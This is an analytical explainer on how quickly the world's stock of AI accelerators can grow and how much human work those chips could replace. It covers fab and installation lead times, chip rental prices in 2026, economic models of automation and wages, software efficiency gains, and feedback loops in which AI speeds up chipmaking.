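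| End of year | One-year delay | Three-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| 2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| 3 | 51.5 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 62.3 | 48.6 |
| 5 | 72.1 | 59.8 |

The stock of accelerators almost doubles in two years with the shorter delay, but takes more than three years to grow that much with the longer one. After three years the difference is 15 million accelerators, and it shrinks only as old chips retire.

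Buyers waiting for new chips compete for existing ones. Patel said in March that some AI companies had agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s for two to three years, although these chips cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run. At such prices, operators have little reason to retire old chips, so the retirement rate falls during a shortage.

Retirement also matters less when the stock is growing quickly. If the stock grows 2.5-fold each year, at least 60% of it is less than a year old. This makes the stock slow to reflect slower growth in factory output. If output stopped growing, the stock would still grow by about 60% in the next year and 38% in the year after, before subtracting retirements.

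Installation adds another delay. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that suppliers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Of these, 16 million were running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months, and later that year that it needed only weeks.

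### When lead times reach a trillion-dollar cluster

Larger investments usually take longer. A 2025 Epoch AI analysis estimates the lead time for each kind of expansion by a single AI company.

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
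| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch summarises the delay as roughly one more year for each tenfold increase in compute. It expects investors to expand in steps and check the returns from each before paying for the next, because a failed thousandfold expansion would be ruinous. The longer each step takes, the longer investors wait for those returns.

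Epoch credits OpenAI with about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2 times a year. A trillion dollars is 67 times as much:

log 67 ÷ log 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years

Counting from mid-2025, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in late 2030. A 67-fold increase equals 1.8 tenfold increases, so a single extra delay of 1.8 years would move the date only to 2032. Epoch's date is later, about 2035, because the delays accumulate.

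Assuming that each 2.2-fold step has to wait for the one before gives a similar date. The first step takes a year and lengthens the lead time by 0.34 years. The next four then take 1.34, 1.68, 2.03 and 2.37 years and bring the stock to $773 billion. Reaching $1 trillion takes another 0.9 years, for a total of 9.3 years, which gives a date of late 2034.

The result is sensitive to the added delay. Epoch's main estimate is a year per tenfold increase, but it also discusses eight months and says that even four is plausible. The same calculation gives mid-2033 with a delay of eight months and early 2032 with a delay of four.

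Epoch gives several reasons why the slowdown could be smaller. Companies can construct a large data centre's buildings in parallel, although they may prefer to learn from the first before starting the next. They can apply for permits before they have the money. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. Investors may also stop waiting for revenue if tests of AI models become good enough to predict it.

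Investors have so far kept funding rapid growth in computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Epoch's starting figure also looks low. The New Carlisle data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic, one of the largest, cost about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. At that price, the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost about $60 billion to build. If that cost grew 2.2 times a year, it would reach a trillion dollars by mid-2029, before any extra delay.

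However, new fabs may be needed sooner than the table indicates. It covers one company at a time, but all AI companies use the same fabs, and those companies together were already spending far more than $300 billion a year in 2026.

### How a 2024 forecast for 2030 has held up

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the computing power used to train the largest AI models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered four possible limits: electricity, chips, training data and the minimum time each training step takes. For each, it estimated the supply in 2030, the share a single company could obtain and the largest training run this would allow, assuming a run lasts two to nine months.

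The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. In its projections, electricity becomes the limit first, followed by chips.

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time per training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

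For chips, Epoch saw packaging and memory as the bottlenecks and expected GPU production to grow 30–100% a year. It expected leading-edge wafer production to grow only 5–20% a year, which seemed sufficient because AI used so few of the wafers. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million.

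By late 2026, chip supply was ahead of that schedule. Better chips account for a factor of 1.35 in the 2.5-fold annual growth, so the quantity of silicon is growing about 85% a year, near the top of Epoch's range. If the stock of 20 million at the end of 2025 also grows 2.5 times a year, it will pass 100 million in autumn 2027.

The study was right about packaging and memory in 2024 and 2025. It mentioned that AI might dominate TSMC's leading-edge production, but left this out of its main forecast. That now looks like its biggest omission, although TSMC has also expanded its 3 nm capacity much faster than the study assumed for leading-edge wafers overall.

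Growth in training runs is harder to check because companies publish little about their newest models. The largest run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The model was released in July 2025, so the records show only that fourfold yearly growth held until mid-2025. If it continued, the largest run would use 2 × 10²⁹ operations by late 2029.

Spending has grown quickly as well. Epoch AI estimated in May that the largest cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and that total AI capital spending would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending gives a second estimate of growth:

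1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 times a year

This is a little below the 2.5 times that chip sales show. Spending includes buildings and deposits for later years, so the two need not match. In early 2026, according to Patel, Google was spending part of its budget on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029.

Spending cannot keep growing at this rate for long without much higher revenue. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to expand further.

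The newest sales figures do not yet show a clear slowdown. Epoch AI sees some signs of one, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which had contributed nothing to the company's sales by July. Quarterly figures can also be uneven. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled because many were a faster model. Doubling every quarter would give 16-fold growth in a year.

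The leading AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows, but only for a time. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch, they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, which leaves it little room to grow, as with AI's share of wafers.

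### Why chips are a tighter limit than electricity

In a 2024 study, Epoch expected the United States to have about 90 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2030, with 30 left for AI after subtracting 60 for other uses. Epoch called its power estimate conservative. The United States probably passed 30 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity in 2026. Europe 2031 puts the world total at about 30 gigawatts at the start of that year, and Patel says that more than 70% of AI data centres are in the United States. He expected the country to add another 20 gigawatts during 2026.

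Electricity is still a serious obstacle for many projects. Arshad (2026) reports in *A 'mismatch in timing'* that data centres' power demand is growing 19% a year and the grid only 2%. But Patel estimates that data centres use 3–4% of the power on the American grid, so 19% growth in their demand adds less than 1% to the total. If their share reaches 10% by 2028, as he expects, the same rate would use almost all of the grid's annual growth.

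Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but cannot deliver it where they need it. New transmission lines take about ten years, according to Epoch's 2024 study, and a new power plant waits about five years to connect to the grid.

Many companies avoid the wait by generating electricity on site. Patel expects about half of the capacity added by the end of the decade to work this way, using gas turbines, ship engines, fuel cells or solar panels with batteries. This costs more, but AI companies can afford it. By his figures, doubling the price of power raises the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour.

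Construction workers may be harder to find than generators. About 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. Building 100 gigawatts at once in the same way would take more than 400,000 workers, so companies want to assemble more of each data centre in factories.

Even so, data centres are easier to expand than chip production. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and data centres are much quicker to build than fabs. In late 2026, chips limited the world's total computing power, while electricity mostly affected where and when companies could install the chips.

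That could change if chip output keeps growing quickly, because power demand depends on it:

growth in power demand = growth in computing power ÷ growth in energy efficiency

The 2024 study found that chips' energy efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.28 a year. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, power demand nearly doubles every year, rising from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 115 gigawatts two years later. If a wafer shortage cuts growth in computing power to 1.5-fold a year, power demand rises by about 20% a year.

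Long-range forecasts differ widely. Gillett cites a projection by Epoch and an energy research institute of 100 gigawatts worldwide in 2030, while Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts in 2031. The 100-gigawatt projection looks too low if the United States alone can add 20 gigawatts a year.

### Updating a forecast when a supplier announces new capacity

TSMC's October 2026 plans include an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan for the first half of 2028 and an earlier start for its second Arizona fab. A forecaster could process news like this in six steps.

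1. **Separate new capacity from new dates.** The Tainan fab is an addition. The Arizona fab was already in TSMC's plans, so starting it earlier adds a few months of output once and leaves later years unchanged.

2. **Convert the announcement into wafers.** TSMC gave no capacity for the Tainan fab, so the forecaster has to assume one, such as 30,000 wafers a month. If the company is converting older lines, the output they lose has to be subtracted.

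3. **Work out when the chips will run.** Wafers take months to process, packaging takes several more weeks and installation can take three months. A fab that starts production in spring 2028 will therefore add few working accelerators before 2029. During the first year of the ramp, it might average half of its full output.

4. **Convert wafers into computing power.** At Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 360,000 wafers a year are enough for 6.5 gigawatts of Rubin chips. If AI gets 86% of them, that is 5.6 gigawatts a year at full output and 2.8 in the first year. Later chips should provide more computing power per wafer.

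5. **Check the other inputs.** By Patel's figures, 5.6 gigawatts would also need about 950,000 memory wafers a year. If memory makers have not planned for them, the forecast for finished accelerators should stay where it was.

6. **Allow for delay or cancellation.** With a 75% chance that the fab opens on time, the expected addition in the first year is 2.1 gigawatts. TSMC has already finished the Arizona building and is installing machines there, so that date deserves more confidence than one for a fab it has only just announced.

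Spending plans can also mislead forecasters. TSMC's unchanged capital spending plan for 2026, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), doesn't rule out greater ambition, because most of the cost of the new fab falls in later years. Analysts expected its capital spending to rise from $60–64 billion in 2026 to $75–90 billion in 2027, 张 reports. In November its board approved another $41 billion, 56% of it for leading-edge wafer production, according to 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速*. This money pays for both announced and unannounced fabs, so a forecaster who adds the capacity implied by the spending to that of the announced fabs counts some of it twice.

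A forecast that assumes a growth rate can also count a new fab twice. A fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month would add 14% to the 210,000 a month that TSMC plans for mid-2027. A forecaster who already assumes that capacity grows 14% a year has in effect included a fab of this size every year, and should raise the forecast only if TSMC announces more than that.

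## Estimating how much human work the chips can replace

Two tests give a rough idea of how much human work AI can take over. The price test shows whether AI is cheaper than a person for a single task, and the quantity test shows how many people's work the available chips can do.

### The price test for one task

AI is the cheaper choice when:

accelerator-hours per human-hour × price per accelerator-hour + supervision and other costs < hourly wage

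An accelerator-hour is one accelerator running for one hour. Suppose an accelerator rents for $2.40 an hour, the highest H100 price Patel had seen by March 2026, and a worker costs $40 an hour, including the taxes and benefits the employer pays. Ignoring other costs, AI is cheaper if it needs fewer than about 17 accelerator-hours (40 ÷ 2.40) to do what the worker does in an hour.

The other costs can exceed the cost of the chips. Suppose each attempt at an hour's worth of work takes one accelerator-hour, half of the attempts fail, and a manager who costs $60 an hour spends six minutes checking each one. Each success then takes two attempts on average, which cost $4.80 in chips and $12 in checking. AI is still much cheaper than the worker, but halving the checking time would save $6, compared with $2.40 from halving the price of chips.

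### How much computing an hour of work takes

The number of accelerator-hours needed to replace an hour of human work is the least certain part of the calculation. A simple starting point is one to one, because the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as an H100, according to an estimate Dwarkesh Patel mentioned in his interview with Dylan Patel. An H100 that could match a $40-an-hour worker day and night would earn $960 a day and repay its five-year cost of about $61,000 in just over two months. But estimates for the brain differ enormously, and a language model may need a different number of operations to do the same work.

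The cost of running real models is a better guide. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 paper from Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, estimates that running these models on rented chips costs $0.12–0.35 per million tokens written. At a rent of $2.74 an hour per accelerator, a million tokens take 0.04–0.13 accelerator-hours.

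Assuming an AI agent writes 1 million to 10 million tokens to do an hour of human work, it needs 0.04 to 1.3 accelerator-hours. The true figure is probably higher for long tasks, because agents spend a lot of computing time rereading documents and their own earlier work, and because Ornn assumes that the chips are never idle.

Ornn also finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. The closed model's price includes the seller's profit, so that model doesn't necessarily use five times as much computing.

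The revenue of AI companies gives a rough check on this estimate. In March, Patel calculated that Anthropic would need about four gigawatts to serve $60 billion of additional yearly revenue. At two kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling and networking, that is enough for two million accelerators, so customers would pay about $3.40 per accelerator-hour. If customers only broke even compared with hiring workers at $40 an hour, replacing an hour of human work would take about 12 accelerator-hours. Customers who save more than they pay get more work from each chip, so the real number should be lower. But some of them use AI for things they would never have paid a person to do, so 12 is only a loose upper limit.

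Older measurements also suggest that AI costs much less than a human expert when it succeeds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested AI agents on software and research tasks that human experts had also done. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what the expert would have cost. This comparison excludes failed runs and the time people need to check whether a run succeeded.

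### How many workers the chips can match

The quantity test converts a stock of chips into years of human work:

worker-years = (accelerators × 8,760 hours × share of time in use × share doing this work) ÷ (accelerator-hours per human-hour × 1,800 hours)

Twenty gigawatts, about what Patel expected the United States to add in 2026, would power 10 million accelerators at two kilowatts each. If they run 60% of the time and an hour of human work takes one accelerator-hour, they would do about 29 million worker-years of work a year, counting 1,800 hours as a worker-year. If an hour of human work takes a tenth of an accelerator-hour, they would do about 290 million.

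This estimate assumes that every chip does work for customers, but AI companies use many of their chips to develop new models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their compute. Its example disclosure, which uses invented figures, allocates 64% to research that makes models more capable and only 19% to serving customers. The example illustrates how much the share serving customers can matter. The table gives millions of worker-years for the same 10 million accelerators.

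| Accelerator-hours per human-hour | All chips serve customers | Half do | A fifth do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 29 | 15 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 290 | 150 | 58 |
| 0.01 | 2,900 | 1,500 | 580 |

Estimates of how many workers the chips could replace differ by a factor of 5,000, from too few to notice in national statistics to most of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. Because the computing needed per task is so uncertain, improving the forecast of chip production by 10% hardly matters. The most useful new evidence would be measurements of accelerator time for complete jobs, including failures.

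A Blackwell Ultra does far more in an hour than an H100, so a forecaster who measures a task on one but counts chips of the other will miscalculate how many workers the chips can replace.

### Where scarce chips go first

When there are too few chips, their rent rises until some users drop out. The highest rent that an employer can pay without losing money is:

highest rent = (wage − supervision and other costs) ÷ accelerator-hours per human-hour

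Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour, an office administrator $40 and a data-entry clerk $16, and AI needs two accelerator-hours to replace an hour of any of them. With no other costs, employers can pay up to $60 per accelerator-hour to replace the engineer, $20 for the administrator and $8 for the clerk. If there are only enough chips to replace the engineers and administrators, the rent settles somewhere between $8 and $20. The clerks then keep their jobs, even though AI would be cheaper than they are if the rent were $2.40. Replacing them becomes worthwhile once more chips push the rent below $8.

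Low-paid work tends to be replaced later, but only if it needs about as much computing as better-paid work. If AI needs just 0.2 accelerator-hours to do an hour of data entry, the clerk's employer can pay up to $80 per accelerator-hour and outbid other employers. Simple, repetitive office work may therefore be replaced early despite its low wages.

Research uses the same chips. An AI company may keep its chips for experiments if it expects a better model to earn more than its current customers would pay. Chip rents can then stay too high for low-value tasks even while the number of chips grows quickly.

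High rents may also change which model people use. Dwarkesh Patel argued that if computing costs rise by the same amount for two models, the better one becomes relatively cheaper. For example, if the better model costs $4 per task and the other costs $3, and both rise by $1, the price ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.25. This assumes that both models need the same amount of computing. If the better model needs twice as much, its cost rises by twice as much and the advantage can disappear.

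### What chips rented for in 2026

The price of renting an H100 rose from $2 an hour in 2024 to as much as $2.40. When new chips are plentiful, old ones should get cheaper every year. Patel describes how the H100's price might then have fallen to $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, because the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips do the same work for less.

His explanation is that new chips are scarce, so the rent depends on how much revenue an H100 can generate. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4 and uses fewer parameters for each token, so an H100 can now produce more and better text than it could three years ago.

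Rents remained high in the autumn. Ornn's index for the H100 reached $3.28 on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October another index, based on completed rentals, stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. These measures use different data, so the gaps between them do not show a trend. The table shows what each price means for the $40 worker.

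| H100 price | Per hour | Break-even accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate of the owner's cost | $1.40 | 29 |
| Highest contract Patel had seen, March | $2.40 | 17 |
| Completed rentals, October | $2.74 | 15 |
| Ornn's index, September | $3.28 | 12 |
| Median advertised price, October | $3.53 | 11 |

Newer chips also became more expensive to rent. Ornn's price for NVIDIA's B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in the three months to early December, and SemiAnalysis's rose from $5.52 to $6.62, according to *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch article. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (中财网, 2026) reports that a cloud company can recover the cost of its chips in about nine months at such rents.

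Other reports from late November suggested the opposite. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reported that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour and that Anthropic returned some chips. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers said that some AI start-ups had rented more servers than they needed.

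The surplus looks real but small so far. Part of it came from a new American rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The head of the cloud company General Compute estimated that the rule might return about one gigawatt to the market, which he thought was too little to cause a glut. Ornn saw a small, one-off fall in rental prices when the rule took effect. SpaceX's reduced price was still above both indices for the B200, though its contracts may cover different chips and terms.

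Rental indices cover only part of the market. Patel says, for example, that more than 98% of CoreWeave's computing capacity is on contracts longer than three years. A company with an old contract can keep paying the old price while its competitors pay much more. Chip sales are an even less direct sign of demand, because NVIDIA has offered up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers.

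### What economic models assume about compute

The price test takes wages and rents as given. If AI takes over a large part of the economy, it will change both, and economists use models of the whole economy to work out how.

Epoch AI's model links investment in chips to automation and growth. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) describe it in *GATE*. Investors buy computing power, which software makes more effective. As developers train models with more effective compute, AI becomes able to do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. In simplified form:

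effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

work on a task AI can do = human labour + effective compute ÷ compute needed per unit of labour

total work = [average of (work on each task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In the model, compute fully replaces people on tasks that AI can do. The exponent ρ determines how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. If ρ is below zero, the tasks that still need people limit total output. Investment adds compute, and adding it quickly costs more. This extra cost represents all the delays in fabs, memory and lithography together, so the model cannot show a shortage of one component. The model also relies on an assumption about how much training compute AI needs to do a given share of tasks, which nobody has measured.

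Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, concentrate on wages. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a human can. In their model, machines can do a share Φ of tasks and people must do the rest. With capital K, which includes computing power, labour L, productivity A and an elasticity σ, output is:

Y = A × [Φ^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Φ)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

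This holds while labour is scarce enough to earn more than capital. Otherwise people also work on tasks that machines can do, output is A × (K + L), and labour earns the same as capital.

For example, let A and L be 1, σ be 0.5 and K be 2. If machines can do half of the tasks, the wage is 1.78. If their share rises to 70% and capital does not grow, the wage falls to 1. If capital doubles at the same time, the wage instead rises slightly, to 1.99. Wages therefore depend on whether capital grows fast enough to offset automation. A chip shortage can hurt workers while some tasks still need people, because it limits the machines that would make those people more productive. Once machines can do every task, more capital no longer raises wages.

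Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, starts from AGI and asks what happens as computing power keeps expanding. He separates "bottleneck" work, which growth depends on, from "supplementary" work, which it does not. The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary jobs. In the long run, wages approach the value of the compute that could do the same job:

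wage = compute needed to reproduce the work × value of compute

This is the price test at its break-even point. If an hour of work takes one accelerator-hour and accelerators rent for $2.40 an hour, the wage approaches $2.40. The wage could be $40 only if the rent were also $40. Scarce chips keep wages up in this model, but in Korinek and Suh's model they can hold wages down before automation is complete.

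Restrepo also concludes that labour's share of income approaches zero, because computing power grows and the number of people does not. How soon this could happen depends on the chips. At one accelerator-hour per human-hour, the 10 million accelerators in the illustration supply less than 1% as much work as the world's 3.6 billion workers. Matching the workers would take 123 times as many accelerators. Reaching that much computing power would take about five years if it grows 2.5-fold a year, or twelve years if it grows 1.5-fold a year. Much human work is physical and would also need robots, so these figures are not forecasts of unemployment.

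Critics doubt that automation will become so complete. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. In the example using Korinek and Suh's formula, even unlimited capital cannot raise output above 4 if people still have to do half of the tasks. Restrepo avoids this limit by assuming that compute can do all the essential work. The disagreement is mostly about that assumption, because the models give similar results when given the same assumptions about which tasks remain for people.

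In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) expected much less from AI in the near term. He combined an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks with another that automation would be profitable for 23% of them. That leaves 4.6% of tasks, and he calculated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

His 23% is in effect the share of tasks where using AI would save money, estimated from the cost of computer vision systems. AI has become much cheaper and more capable since then, so the figure is no longer a reliable estimate. But his method is still useful, because it counts only the tasks where AI saves money and only the amount it saves.

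### Software gets more work from each chip

A forecast based on chips alone could be badly wrong if better software reduces the computing that each task needs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were among the best in the world, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

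At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 Blackwell Ultras, a tiny part of a stock of many millions, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If this also applied to running models, then about 15 months from now, an hour of human work that takes one accelerator-hour today would take a tenth of an accelerator-hour. The same chips could then do the work of 290 million people instead of 29 million, a faster increase than any chipmaker could achieve by expanding production.

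But the sixfold figure is for the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability, and the compute needed to run it may fall more slowly. Employers may also want the newest model for difficult work, and that model may use more compute per task because it generates longer reasoning.

Smaller experiments showed much slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using publicly known methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it another 3.7 times as efficient. Together that is about a 44-fold gain in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

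The difference may come from the size of the models. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help only when a developer uses a lot of compute. In his invented example, a method improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. Small experiments would miss most of that gain. Developers also need large amounts of compute to benefit from some of the best software.

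Kaplan's data show that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks, is another source of progress. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, but their scores on Anthropic's general index of ability rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The gains came from reinforcement learning at a later stage. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the scores don't show how much compute Anthropic saved. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

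Software progress weakens the chip limit considerably but does not remove it. A forecaster should include software progress as a separate growth rate and show results for, at a minimum, twofold and sixfold yearly gains. Over three years, the cumulative gains at these two rates differ by a factor of 27.

### Why cheaper AI work can need more chips

Better software does not necessarily reduce demand for chips. When a task takes less computing, it costs less, and employers give AI tasks that used to be too expensive. The total depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly the quantity of AI work responds to its price. If the price falls in line with the computing needed, then:

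new chip demand ÷ old chip demand = (gain in efficiency)^(ε − 1)

Suppose software becomes six times as efficient. If ε is 1.5, people buy almost 15 times as much AI work, and chip demand rises 2.4-fold. If ε is 0.5, they buy only 2.4 times as much, and chip demand falls by 59%. If ε is exactly 1, chip demand stays the same.

Prices in 2026 suggest that demand responded strongly to cheaper AI work. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that tokens became cheaper during the year while chips became more expensive to rent. We would expect this if cheaper AI work attracted so many new uses that demand grew faster than the supply of chips. But models also became more capable, which would have raised demand even at constant prices.

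The response could weaken, as 中财网 reports signs that growth in token use and AI spending is slowing. Companies that rent chips and sell tokens are also under pressure from both chip rental prices and token prices, so they must get more tokens out of each chip to break even.

Efficient software can also keep old chips in use. Ornn argues that open-weight models are often cheap enough to run on older hardware, so those chips stay useful for longer than their owners assume in their accounts. This adds to the supply of computing power without any new wafers.

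### When chips are not the limit

A simple way to tell whether chips limit the use of AI in a particular kind of work is to ask whether employers would hand the work to AI if computing were free. If they would, the supply or price of chips is the limit. Otherwise, AI may not do the work well enough, a law or professional rule may require a person, or the employer may not have reorganised the work yet.

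Studies of employment up to 2025 mostly point to these other causes. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records. Many used chatbots, which saved them only about 3% of their time on average. The study ruled out average effects larger than 1% on earnings or working hours. A chatbot costs an employer very little, so expensive chips cannot explain such a small effect.

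*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear disruption to American employment as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared, but averages can hide changes in particular groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these jobs fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, while older workers in the same jobs saw no such decline. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate work, though AI's effect is hard to separate from other changes in hiring.

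These studies end before the AI agents of 2026, which can work alone for much longer. The abilities that matter for AI research have kept improving rapidly and have become harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the evaluator METR. The effect on jobs could therefore be much larger now than in 2025. It could also be delayed, because companies need time to change how they work and often reduce hiring before they dismiss anyone.

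Regulation can also limit AI by changing who may use the chips. The American rule on remote access takes computing power away from Chinese companies without reducing the world's supply, since other customers can rent the same chips.

These limits can be combined in one calculation. Suppose a country has 100 million office workers, AI can do 40% of their work and the law allows AI to do 90% of that, which is the work of 36 million people. If employers have adopted AI for a fifth of it, AI does the work of 7.2 million people. The 10 million accelerators in the earlier illustration, with half of them serving customers and one accelerator-hour needed per human-hour, can do the work of about 15 million, so more chips would not replace any more workers at this level of adoption. Once adoption passes about 40%, all of that capacity is in use, and AI can take over more office work only as fast as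 the supply of chips or the efficiency of software grows.

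## Judging whether AI can speed up chipmaking

AI could ease the shortage of chips by helping companies design better ones and build factories faster. The extra chips could then run more AI, which could do more of this work. Some researchers expect this loop to keep accelerating growth. Others think the supply of machines and the time it takes to process wafers would hold chip production close to its present growth rate for years.

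### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill make the case for acceleration in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. They describe three ways better AI could lead to still better AI, and estimate the chance that each would keep accelerating by itself.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
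|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms and training data | Months, to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Many months, to adapt factories and make the new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years, to build new fabs | About 80% |

They expect AI to take over software research first and chip production last, because robotics has advanced slowly. They put the chance of acceleration at about 90% if all three loops are running. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, so the real chances are lower.

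Their test is whether doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. For chip technology, the input is research and the output is computing power per dollar. Suppose each doubling of all the research done so far produces r doublings of computing power, and AI does all the research, so that twice the computing power means twice as much research each year. Then:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^((1 − r) ÷ r)

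If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5 months and the third takes 6. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before.

Historically, r has been about 5, according to Forethought. Figures in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* give a similar result. Investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold:

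log 1,000,000 ÷ log 18 ≈ 4.8

That period ended just as the cost per transistor began to level off, so r is probably lower now. Past research also combined engineers' ideas with more and more test wafers and machines, while AI would add only the ideas. Forethought accepts that both points reduce r but still thinks it is above 1. The loop would still accelerate if r fell from 5 to 2, so the argument can hold even if the historical figure is much too high.

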